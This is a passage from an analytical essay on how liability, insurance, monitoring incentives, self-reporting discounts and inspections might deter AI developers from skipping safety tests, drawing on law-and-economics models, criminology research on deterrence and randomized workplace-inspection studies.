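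Liability can also affect whether a firm goes ahead with a risky project at all, which a safety rule can't do as well. Suppose a developer has run the required tests, but releasing its model still carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, or $1 billion of expected harm. If the release would earn the developer $400 million after the cost of testing, society would be better off without it. The safety rule gives the developer no reason to hold back, and if the developer has only $3 billion to lose, strict liability adds just $30 million to its expected costs.

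*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) explains safety rules as a response to mistakes by courts, which make liability unpredictable and discourage firms from activities that would benefit society. Firms' inability to pay damages can't fully explain these rules, since governments also regulate large companies with plenty of assets and insurance. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that complying with a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the damages it pays.

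This conflicts with the legal principle Shavell relied on, that obeying a regulation does not make a firm immune from liability. Which view is better depends partly on how much of the danger the standard covers. If a law required tests for hacking ability but the accident came from something nobody had thought to test, immunity would have removed one of the developer's few reasons to look further. The case for immunity therefore seems weakest where regulators know least, as is probably the case with new AI models.

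### When firms don't know what a court will require

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a reason for combining liability with regulation that doesn't depend on bankruptcy or on victims failing to sue. Under a negligence rule, a firm must choose its level of care before it knows how much care a court will demand.

Let C(x) be the cost of care, A(x) the expected harm, and R(x) the chance that a court will find that care of x was too little. The firm wants C(x) + A(x)R(x) to be as small as possible. Let x* be the level of care that is best for society. For Kolstad and colleagues, what matters is how a little more care at that point would change the firm's costs:

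C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] − A(x*)q(x*)

C′ is the cost of one more unit of care, and q is how much that unit lowers the chance of losing in court. The firm takes less care than x* if the expression is positive and more if it is negative.

The expression has two parts because extra care helps the firm in two ways. It makes harm less likely, but the firm undervalues this effect because it benefits only in cases it would have lost. Extra care also improves the firm's chances in court, which is no benefit to society in itself. When the firm has little idea what a court will demand, one more week of testing barely changes those chances, so q is small and the firm takes too little care. When it knows roughly what a court will demand, a small safety margin improves its chances a lot, and it takes too much care. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of high uncertainty and car accidents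 as an example of low uncertainty. An AI developer with few precedents to go by is closer to the genetic engineering case.

A safety rule can correct the shortfall. Suppose courts never accept less care than the regulator's minimum. A minimum somewhat below x* rules out the most lenient verdicts, which gives the firm more reason to raise its care towards x*. If the minimum were x* itself, a firm that only just met it would expect to lose almost every case, so it would take more care than x*. Kolstad and colleagues therefore concluded that the regulator should set the minimum below x* when firms are also liable.

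In a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the paper's proof. The proof multiplies the average harm by the chance of losing in court. But courts in the model demand more care when the harm turns out to be greater, so a firm tends to lose the more expensive cases and pays more than the average. Ewerhart and Schmitz repaired the proof by assuming that courts award the damage expected beforehand, and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on whatever shifts the court's view. They called these assumptions mild, but the one about damages seems less so after a catastrophe, when victims would sue for their actual losses.

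The advice to set a low standard also assumes that firms can pay. If the invented firm pays only 3% of the harm, both of its reasons for taking extra care weaken, and the regulator can't count on lawsuits to make up the difference. The lower a firm's assets, the closer the standard should be to x*, which is also the pattern in Shavell's table.

*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason for using both. When accidents kill or seriously injure people, courts can only partly compensate the victims, so negligence liability falls short even if the firm is solvent. A safety rule can then make a higher standard of negligence workable.

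### Compulsory insurance

The invented firm would never choose to insure itself against the full $100 billion. If it ran the tests, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $1 billion. Only $30 million of the premium would cover losses that the firm would otherwise bear, and the rest would protect its victims. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no insurance, and that even a firm that dislikes risk buys none if its assets are low enough.

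A law could require a firm to carry insurance to operate. The effect depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is.

If the insurer can tell whether the firm ran the tests, it will charge $1 billion if it did and $1.5 billion if it didn't. The $500 million difference equals the expected harm the tests prevent and exceeds their $200 million cost, so the firm runs them. It also drops any release that wouldn't earn enough to cover the premium. The firm would still run the tests if it had to insure only part of the $100 billion. Shavell's 2005 paper studies a common kind of rule that counts a firm's own assets towards the required total. If that total were a little over $40 billion, skipping the tests would add more than $200 million to the firm's costs, which is more than it would save. A firm that ran the tests would pay a premium of about $370 million.

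If the insurer can't tell whether a firm ran the tests, it charges the same premium either way. A fully insured firm then loses even the $15 million incentive it started with and has no financial reason to run them. Shavell observed that insurers can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device but not how well it trains its operators. Skipped tests might be hard to spot too, since the insurer would receive a safety report and couldn't easily tell which version of the model it described. A third-party auditor who checked this would make insurance work better and also help the regulator.

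Losing the $15 million incentive matters little, because it was too small to persuade the firm to run the tests. The danger is greater for richer firms. A company with $50 billion expects skipped tests to add $250 million to its liability, so strict liability alone is enough to make it run them. Full insurance at a flat premium would remove that incentive. If the law instead counted the company's own assets and required insurance only for the other $50 billion, the company would still lose everything in an accident. Its incentive would fall only to about $247 million, because the premium would leave it with slightly less to lose. Legislators who are unsure how much insurers can observe should therefore let firms count their own assets.

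Another objection is that compulsory insurance shuts out firms that can't afford the premium, even when their work is worth the risk. Shavell replies that this is mainly a problem for individuals, because a firm can borrow against its future profits. He does accept that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the people at risk are a firm's own customers, because customers who know the risk will already pay less for a dangerous product.

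The law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care, but it is a blunt way to exclude firms. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would turn away owners who would gladly have paid for the risk. He finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care firms take, and that either may be better when they can't. Some governments have forbidden liability insurance. Shavell noted in 1986 that the Soviet Union did so, apparently because officials feared that it would weaken deterrence.

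The assumption I trust least is that insurers charge the right price. In Shavell's model, they know how likely an accident is at each level of care, but nobody knows this for a kind of accident that has never happened. The firm might still run the tests if its premium were too high or too low overall, because its decision depends on the discount for testing. But if the insurer believed that the tests lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the discount on full cover would be $100 million, and the firm would pay the higher premium and skip the tests.

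### Why a firm may prefer not to look

The analysis so far treats the firm as one person who knows whether it ran the tests. In a large company, employees may break a safety rule without the directors knowing. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines what happens when the company has to pay for such violations. The company can discourage violations by monitoring its staff. But monitoring also produces reports and witnesses that investigators can use, so the company is more likely to be penalized for the violations that still occur.

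Suppose the penalty is $500 million and that monitoring has the effects shown in the table, which are invented.

| | Chance of a violation | Chance of a penalty if there is one | Expected cost to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm does not monitor | 20% | 10% | $10 million |
| Firm monitors | 12% | 40% | $24 million |

Monitoring prevents two in five violations, but it raises the firm's expected penalties by $14 million, in addition to the cost of the monitoring itself. A firm that cares only about money will therefore prefer not to monitor. A larger penalty strengthens that incentive. If the penalty were $1 billion, monitoring would raise expected penalties by $28 million.

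The problem arises whenever monitoring increases the chance that a violation is penalized by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of a violation. Here, monitoring makes a penalty for a violation four times as likely but reduces the chance of a violation by a factor of only 1.67. If monitoring had brought that chance below 5%, the firm's expected penalties would have fallen.

One remedy is a lower penalty for firms that monitor. The two expected costs are equal when

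12% × 40% × penalty = $10 million

which gives a penalty of about $208 million. Below that, monitoring is the cheaper choice, provided it costs nothing. If it costs $2 million, the penalty has to be below about $167 million. The legislature could also leave the penalty at $500 million for firms that monitor and raise it above $1.2 billion for those that don't. This keeps the expected cost of violations at $24 million instead of letting it fall to $10 million, so it is the better remedy if firms can pay that much and the statutory cap allows it.

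Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argued that a single fixed penalty is a poor way to encourage companies to prevent violations, look for them, and report what they find. They favoured making a company pay something for a violation even if it did everything right, so that it still bears the cost of its risky business, and much more if it failed to monitor or report.

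Firms have other reasons to monitor. For example, an employee who skips safety tests might cause an accident that ruins the company. These reasons weaken Arlen's objection to fixed penalties but don't remove it, because they have to be worth more than $14 million plus the cost of monitoring. A harder problem to answer is that a company could earn the lower penalty with a compliance programme that exists only on paper. A regulator that can't judge whether monitoring was genuine should be wary of offering a large discount for it.

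If third-party audits are mandatory, a firm can no longer choose not to look for problems. In the skipped-tests example, the chance that somebody notices is 50%. Adding an auditor who reports to the authority and has an independent 60% chance of noticing raises the combined chance to 80%. With the other steps unchanged, the detection probability rises from 19.6% to 31.4%, and the fine that cancels the $200 million gain falls from $1.02 billion to about $638 million. However, the firm still controls much of what the auditor sees. If audit findings can only increase its penalties, the firm will want the narrowest audit the law permits.

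### The discount for self-reporting

A firm that finds a violation must then decide whether to report it to the authority. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that the authority can get firms to report without giving up deterrence. A firm that stays silent faces an expected sanction of pf, so reporting is cheaper if the fine for firms that report is slightly less than pf.

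Suppose the fine for skipping the tests is $1.5 billion and the detection probability is 19.6%, so a firm that stays silent expects to pay $294 million on average. If the fine for firms that report themselves is reduced to $290 million, a firm that has skipped the tests will report. A firm deciding whether to skip them still expects to pay about $290 million whether or not it reports, so it is deterred almost as much as before. The authority saves the cost of investigating firms that confess, and a firm that dislikes risk can pay a certain fine instead of risking a much larger one. An early report may also allow the developer to withdraw the model before anyone gets hurt.

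Firms will confess in exchange for a reduced fine only if they expect silence to cost them more. If the detection probability were 2%, a firm that stayed silent would pay $30 million on average, so no firm would confess in exchange for a $290 million fine. The authority could get reports by cutting the fine below $30 million, but a firm could then save $200 million by skipping the tests, confess, and still be more than $170 million ahead. If an authority dismisses its inspectors because many firms are confessing, the confessions will stop, because firms will no longer expect to be caught.

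A discount large enough to make firms report violations may still be too small to make them monitor for violations. In the monitoring example, a firm that finds a violation and stays silent faces a 40% chance of a $500 million penalty, so it will report if the reduced penalty is just under $200 million. But a firm that monitors and reports everything then expects to pay 12% of $200 million, or $24 million, which is the same as without the discount and more than the $10 million it would expect to pay if it didn't monitor. Monitoring becomes worthwhile only if the penalty for a reported violation falls below about $83 million or the penalty for firms that didn't monitor rises.

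A firm might also wait to confess until an investigator is about to find the violation. If it could always do this, it would pay the $290 million only 19.6% of the time, an average of $57 million, and skipping the tests would be profitable again. The authority can prevent this by giving the discount only to firms that report promptly and before an investigation begins.

Confessing can also cost a firm more than the fine, because customers may leave and victims who learn who harmed them may sue. If those losses come to $100 million, the firm will confess only if the reduced fine is below about $214 million. If they exceed about $366 million, the firm will stay silent even if the authority waives the fine. The law could keep reports confidential or stop victims from using them in court, but then victims might never learn who harmed them, and the firm would have less to fear from liability.

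## Crime research and surveys of managers: where the claim about certainty comes from

Policy writers who rank certainty above severity often cite one review of research on street crime, Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). The US National Institute of Justice summarized the review for policymakers in a fact sheet, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which called the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." *Deterrence*, Nagin's 2017 restatement of the review, makes a narrower claim than the fact sheet, and the difference matters when applying the claim to companies.

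### What the crime studies measured

Nagin set aside most of the research on prison. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s compared crime rates across US states with the chance of prison and the time prisoners served. But crime rates also affect how states punish, and people in prison can't commit crimes outside it, so a low crime rate in a harsh state doesn't show that the threat of prison deterred anyone. Later studies followed states over time but used the number of prisoners per head, which combines certainty and severity in one figure.

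That left five studies he found convincing. Raphael and Ludwig looked at Richmond, Virginia, where federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes, and found no apparent deterrent effect. Lee and McCrary searched Florida records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when adult courts take over, and found almost none. Hjalmarsson used a national survey to study the same transition. Young men who had reached it put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

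The other two studies did find deterrence. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one, though the extra prison years probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, and found that the threat of imminent jail, even a short stay, was a powerful reason to pay.

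Nagin inferred from these results that longer sentences bring diminishing returns. A short sentence deters much more than no sentence, but adding years to a long one deters little more, and possibly no more. He didn't conclude that severity is irrelevant. The people in the fines trial paid because something unpleasant would soon have happened to them if they hadn't.

Nagin's evidence that certainty deters crime comes from policing. In one randomised experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence prevents crime. He found only limited evidence that they deter by catching people afterwards, and little reason to think that faster responses or better investigations lead to many more arrests.

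One of his examples gives reason to doubt that the result extends to companies. In September 1944, the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected. Skipping a safety test and misreporting it is much more like fraud than robbery.

Nagin also divided the certainty of punishment into steps, from being caught to being sentenced. He saw no reason why equal increases in the likelihood of each step should deter equally, and nearly all the evidence concerned the chance of being caught, so he restated the principle as the certainty of *apprehension*. Hjalmarsson's result fits this version better than the older one, since the young men thought jail had become more likely but apparently did not change their behavior.

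One explanation is that arrest itself is costly. Friends and family disapprove and jobs disappear, whatever the court later decides.

### How the claim entered AI policy

In March 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers. In it, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise lawmakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter. On the last question they cite Nagin's 2013 review for the statement that "the certainty of apprehension and punishment matters far more than the severity of punishment." They infer that investing in monitoring and detection may be more valuable than raising statutory penalties, and that well-publicised enforcement may matter more for its effect on everyone else than on the defendant.

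Curl and Rozenshtein also say that a small fine can become a cost of doing business and that a large one may deter only if detection is a real possibility. This part of their argument follows from the arithmetic of expected sanctions and doesn't depend on evidence from criminology.

The inference about monitoring is shakier, although "may" makes it a modest one. It treats apprehension and punishment together, although Nagin deliberately separated them. If his version is right, a law that helps an authority notice skipped tests might deter more than one that helps it win in court, even if both raised p by the same amount. The review also covers only people who commit ordinary crimes, while the primer covers everyone from chip manufacturers to chatbot users. Someone who makes fake intimate images of a classmate may be rather like the offenders in Nagin's studies, but a company deciding when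 to release a model is much less like them.

### Do the reasons apply to firms?

A finding about burglars could hold for companies if the reasons behind it did. Some of them plainly don't.

Extra prison years add little to the threat of a sentence if offenders discount the future. Suppose an offender gives each year of a sentence 20% less weight than the year before. Ten years in prison then count as about 4.46 immediate years and twenty years as about 4.94, so doubling the sentence adds only 11% to the threat. A company's fine isn't spread over decades, so doubling it from $500 million to $1 billion doubles the loss, as long as the company can pay. Appeals may delay payment for years, but the delay reduces the weight of large and small fines by the same proportion.

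Impulsiveness also doesn't apply well to corporate decisions. A drunk man in a fight isn't thinking about sentencing law, but several people usually have weeks to decide whether to release a model without its final tests. Braithwaite and Geis argued in 1982 that deterrence should work better on corporate crime than on traditional crime because companies take calculated risks and almost never commit crimes of passion.

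I think their argument undermines the usual case for certainty. The more calculating a firm is, the less it should matter whether the expected sanction rises through a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty, leaving aside Becker's exception for those who prefer risk. Some evidence suggests the two have equal effects. In EPA-funded research, regulated facilities responded as strongly to larger fines as to likelier ones.

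Nagin's curve might even be a reason to raise penalties for some firms. He found that lengthening already long sentences added little deterrence, while the fines trial suggested that short sentences do matter. A $1 million fine on a company worth $100 billion seems closer to a night in jail than to a twenty-year sentence. If the comparison holds, raising the fine could deter.

Two other reasons apply at least partly to companies. According to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, which includes the National Institute of Justice, harsher punishment fails partly because criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. Companies can pay lawyers to read the statute, but the managers who make the decisions may still have only a vague idea of what it says. The second reason is that being caught can hurt a company whatever the fine, much as being arrested hurts a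 person. Customers and staff may leave a developer once they learn that it faked a safety report. This effect depends on the discovery becoming public, so it would be weaker under confidential monitoring.

The sentinel effect is the hardest to apply to AI developers, because nobody patrols a software company. The nearest equivalent might be an outside examiner who sits with the developer's staff while they run the tests, rather than one who reads the report six months later. Nagin's evidence on policing would support having the examiner present, but applying it to AI developers is guesswork.

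### Nursing homes in Australia

One way to find out whether firms respond to certainty is to ask the people who run them. Braithwaite returned to the question with data a few years after his paper with Geis. He and Makkai described *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) as the first quantitative study of how perceived threats affect compliance by organisations, not just individuals.

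Between May 1988 and March 1990, the researchers interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 Australian nursing homes. The federal government had introduced 31 standards of care after a series of scandals over neglected residents, and an inspection team had just rated each home on all of them. If deterrence theory is right that fear of penalties affects any organisation through its chief executive, it should do so in these homes. They were small, with about 40 employees on average, and 76% of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions.

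Braithwaite and Makkai asked each director how likely the government was to detect a home that continually failed six standards, how likely each penalty was after detection, and how bad that penalty would be. The penalties ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. On average, the directors put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42%. The researchers thought these beliefs were unrealistically high.

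They then compared the beliefs with how well each home complied, using both the inspectors' ratings and the directors' own. Almost nothing matched:

| What the director believed | Correlation with inspectors' ratings | Correlation with directors' own ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of federal detection | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Chance of state detection | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Chance of losing all federal funding, once detected | −0.06 | 0.00 |
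| Severity of losing all federal funding | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Severity of losing the licence | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost of all penalties together | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Only the belief about detection by state governments, which still had some powers over the homes, had a statistically significant link with compliance. The correlation was 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences in compliance between homes. The link held in some of the analyses that controlled for factors such as the age and location of the home, but not in the one that included every penalty at once.

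This study seems to me to offer only weak evidence that certainty beats severity for firms, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. Of the full set of 34 correlations, two passed the usual 5% test, and chance alone would produce one or two. The certainty of a *penalty* after detection did no better than its severity. If the state result is real, it gives weak support to Nagin's emphasis on being caught.

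Braithwaite and Makkai tried hard to find groups that fit the theory. They looked for stronger deterrence among owners, profit-making homes, directors who had thought about the penalties, unemotional directors and directors who believed less in the law, but found it in none of these groups.

Flaws in the data could explain some of the failure. A minority of the directors struggled with the questions and told the interviewers they were guessing, and such errors push correlations towards zero. The researchers also had no direct measure of each home's gain from breaking the rules, although classifying the standards by how much they cost to meet didn't help. The study also can't show what would happen if detection became much more or less likely, because every home knew that inspectors would come and check every standard, which is not true of any AI developer.

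A follow-up study, *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), found slightly more support for the claim about certainty. It reported partial confirmation that homes complied better when their directors thought detection was likely. The study used panel data, which record the same homes more than once. This is an improvement because a single interview can't easily show whether the belief or the conduct came first.

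### Do firms notice when others are punished?

General deterrence requires companies to hear about penalties imposed on others. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) chose eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000, such as a $4.5 million penalty on a Louisiana chemical company for leaking ozone-depleting gases. They telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same states and industries. About 80% of those approached agreed to take part, and roughly 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

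Most respondents knew that companies were being punished, but fewer knew the details. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it, while 89% could recall at least one fine on another company and 31% could recall somebody going to prison.

The respondents were especially bad at judging the severity of penalties. After hearing what the company in the case had done, many couldn't guess the fine. Of those who did, 68% guessed too low by about a factor of ten, and only 4% guessed too high by as much. Even among people who had heard of the case, 59% were too low. Respondents thought detection fairly likely, with a median estimate of 70%, but individual answers ranged from nearly 0% to 100%.

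If managers are wrong by a factor of ten about penalties that an authority has already imposed and announced, many may never notice when a legislature doubles the maximum fine in the hope of deterring firms. But the survey doesn't show that they would notice a rise in the chance of detection either.

Some 63% of firms said they had at some time acted in response to another firm's penalty. Most often they had reviewed their compliance programmes, though 32% of facilities had changed equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimated, on several assumptions, that 10% to 20% had responded to the particular case they were asked about.

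Facilities whose managers could describe specific examples of enforcement were more likely to have acted, but fear doesn't seem to explain this. Facilities whose managers thought detection and a fine more likely, or expected a larger fine, were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of these firms already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check that they were complying and reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

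I find this plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The researchers asked about current beliefs but about actions at any time in the past, so a firm might have acted out of a fear that had since faded. They also asked how likely *a* violator was to be caught, and an honest manager may have answered with a less careful company in mind.

They warn that the survey provides little evidence about the early years of a regulatory programme, when news of a penalty may matter much more. By 2005 American firms had lived with serious environmental enforcement for more than a quarter of a century, and many took it for granted. The warning bears directly on new AI laws, because a developer that has never seen a violator punished would be learning of enforcement for the first time.

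The same team also interviewed managers at 35 electroplating and chemical plants. In *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) concluded that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than penalties against the firm itself or news of penalties against other firms. This somewhat supports steady monitoring over occasional severe penalties, although years of enforcement include plenty of both. Deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones, so it may work less well on AI developers that are among the richest firms in the world.

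### What managers say they would do

Another approach is to describe a situation and ask managers how they would act. In a factorial survey, researchers write a short story, or vignette, about an offence and vary details such as how often inspectors visit or whether the company has an internal hotline. Simpson and colleagues used this method to compare punitive regulation with self-regulation, which researchers had rarely done. They asked two groups of business managers how likely they would be to commit two kinds of environmental offence.

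An earlier vignette study by Paternoster and Simpson, *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), suggests why average effects can look so weak. When respondents had strong moral objections to an offence, its costs and benefits hardly affected their answers. When their objections were weak, the threat of formal and informal sanctions deterred them. If most managers at a firm would never fake a safety report, surveying all of them will reveal little about the few who might, who are the people the penalty is meant to deter.

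If a researcher assigns the details of a vignette at random, any difference in the answers must come from those details, not from hidden differences between cautious and reckless managers. The nursing-home study could not rule out such hidden differences. Stated choices can also separate influences that occur together in real life. Earnhart and Friesen used them to distinguish the experience of paying a penalty from the belief that future penalties will be more likely or larger.

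But the surveys show what changes managers' answers, which may not be what changes their decisions. People risk nothing by telling a researcher that they would obey the law, and some will say so because it sounds better. Unlike answering a questionnaire, a real decision to release an untested model would involve several people, a deadline and perhaps a competitor about to launch.

A vignette also gives managers facts that they lack in practice. If the fine in the vignette has doubled to $2 million, every reader knows it. In the EPA survey, most people who guessed at a fine were far off. So a vignette can show how managers would respond to a change they knew about, but still badly overstate the effect if a legislature made that change.

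Surveys of perceived risk record what managers believe, however muddled, and researchers can compare those beliefs with official records of what the firms did. But they can't rule out that something else produced both the beliefs and the conduct. A manager who takes compliance seriously may run a clean plant and also think detection is likely because she pays attention to inspectors. In that case, raising the chance of detection would not make a careless manager take compliance as seriously as she does.

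*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) pooled research on laws, punishments and regulatory programmes aimed at corporate offending. Single measures, including punishment, had no consistent deterrent effect, and the clearest results came from combinations. That is a reason to doubt that either higher fines or more detection would do much alone. The review can't show which of the two matters more, because when an authority inspects, fines and advises the same firms, nobody can tell which of these changed their conduct.

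## Randomised studies of inspections and auditors

Regulators tend to inspect firms they already suspect, which makes it hard to judge whether inspections work. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives about another difficulty: workplace injuries usually fall back after an unusually bad year, so an inspector who arrives after one may get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway. Choosing firms for inspection by lottery avoids both problems.

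### Safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. These single-site firms were mostly small, averaging 34 employees. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the others.

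Both estimates are rough. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 16% for the number of injuries and from about 8% to 40% for their cost. (The abstract prints the limits as −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083, which fit the two percentages only if they are logarithms.)

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of firms' own injury logs, because inspections can change how firms keep those logs. An inspector who finds an incomplete log will tell the firm to keep it properly, so recorded injuries can rise even as the workplace gets safer. The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

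The study found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive, but none was statistically significant. The evidence is better for employment, where the confidence interval runs from −0.5% to 5.8%, than for sales, where it runs from −8.4% to 8.8%. The study could therefore have missed a fairly serious loss of sales.

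The study's weak point is its comparison group. A review by the Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate and classed the study as nonexperimental. Levine and colleagues knew which firms had been picked in the lottery but not which had been passed over, so they chose comparison firms by matching. Some comparison firms may have been picked and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

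### The federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year and listed those with the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, OSHA's software picked some at random, and the researchers could identify the ones it didn't pick.

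Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for inspection reduced injuries that kept somebody off work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, where the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

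The gap between 9% in California and 4% here is smaller than it looks, because many workplaces that were not selected in the federal lottery were inspected later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a further analysis of the same programme, reports that four years after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected workplaces and 28% of the others. Over the full five years, the average difference in the share inspected was only about 50 percentage points. In this analysis, selection reduced serious injuries by 3.5%, so an actual inspection would reduce them by roughly twice that, or 7%. Johnson and colleagues' own estimate is 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, which is close to the California result.

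Chance could explain any remaining difference. The California interval extends down to 2%, and the federal estimate of 3.5% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The federal result is just significant at the 5% level, but it is fragile, because the earlier version narrowly missed that level and differed only modestly in its sample and period.

The studies also measured different things in different places. The federal workplaces were larger, usually with at least 40 employees, and reported their own injuries to OSHA. If inspections improved their record-keeping, the true fall in injuries was larger than the reported one. Leaving out workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor records raised the estimated fall from 3.5% to 4.0%. But some firms may have hidden injuries to avoid another inspection, which would make inspections look more effective than they were.

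The federal study is better evidence on whether inspections work, because it is much larger and is based on a real lottery. Judging by both studies, an inspection probably prevents some injuries, perhaps 4% to 9%.

### What an inspection buys

A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency pays about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided if an inspection prevents 0.8 of them, and about $1,400 if it prevents 2.4. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury in 2005, the middle of their study period, cost workers, employers and the rest of society $41,625. At that figure, the savings would match OSHA's spending if an inspection prevented a twelfth of an injury, about a tenth of the lower estimate of 0.8.

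This calculation leaves out what firms spend on guards, training and repairs after a visit. That spending probably wasn't ruinous, since the federal study found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival, but it could be much larger than $3,400.

Levine gave Congress a far higher figure for California, about $230,000 saved per inspection over five years. He assumed that an inspection reduces every cost of injuries by 26%, the measured fall in compensation costs. The same method gives about $86,000 if the 9.4% fall in the number of injuries is used instead.

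The benefit of inspections also depends on which workplaces OSHA visits. It covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, as Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) notes. OSHA built its inspection lists from each workplace's injury rate two years earlier. That rate may reflect one unlucky year, and a large plant with a moderate rate can have more injuries than a small plant with a very high one.

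Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They trained the models on half of the lottery sample and tested them on the other half. Inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted reduction in injuries could have prevented up to twice as many injuries, and inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well.

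These gains come from a simulation, which assumes that firms don't change their conduct when the selection rule changes. A firm that knew the rule might report fewer injuries. A later essay, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), also acknowledged concerns about fairness and about "black box" predictions that are hard to explain. The method needs thousands of comparable sites and years of injury records, so it offers little to a regulator of a few AI developers.

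### Do firms respond to the threat of a visit?

OSHA's inspectors cite violations, discuss safety with managers and order repairs, so the advice or repairs could explain the fall in injuries. A fine may follow a few weeks later, and OSHA often reduces it if the firm fixes the problem at once.

Injuries probably did not fall mainly because managers feared another visit from the same programme. A workplace that had just had a full inspection was exempt from the programme for two years, or three from 2009, so injuries fell while the chance of another scheduled visit was unusually low. Managers may not have known about the exemption, though, and a complaint or an accident could still bring an inspector back.

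Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the threat of inspection alone reduced injuries. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for OSHA's list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below it. But among workplaces near the cutoff that OSHA had not selected, those above it had no fewer injuries than those below. The most precise of the three comparisons rules out a reduction in injuries of more than about 4%.

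OSHA never told workplaces that they were on the list, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly respond to a risk they didn't know about. The result is therefore weak evidence against detection as a deterrent. It contradicts only the standard model's assumption that firms know p, the chance of being penalised.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. People who received a letter reported more income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. People who had been audited also reported substantially more income the next year, apparently because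 they now thought detection more likely.

The letters are the clearest evidence in these studies that the *perceived* chance of detection changes conduct, because they contained no advice or repair orders. But the recipients were individuals who would pay any penalty themselves. In a company, the legal department might receive the letter while a manager with a deadline decides whether to skip the tests.

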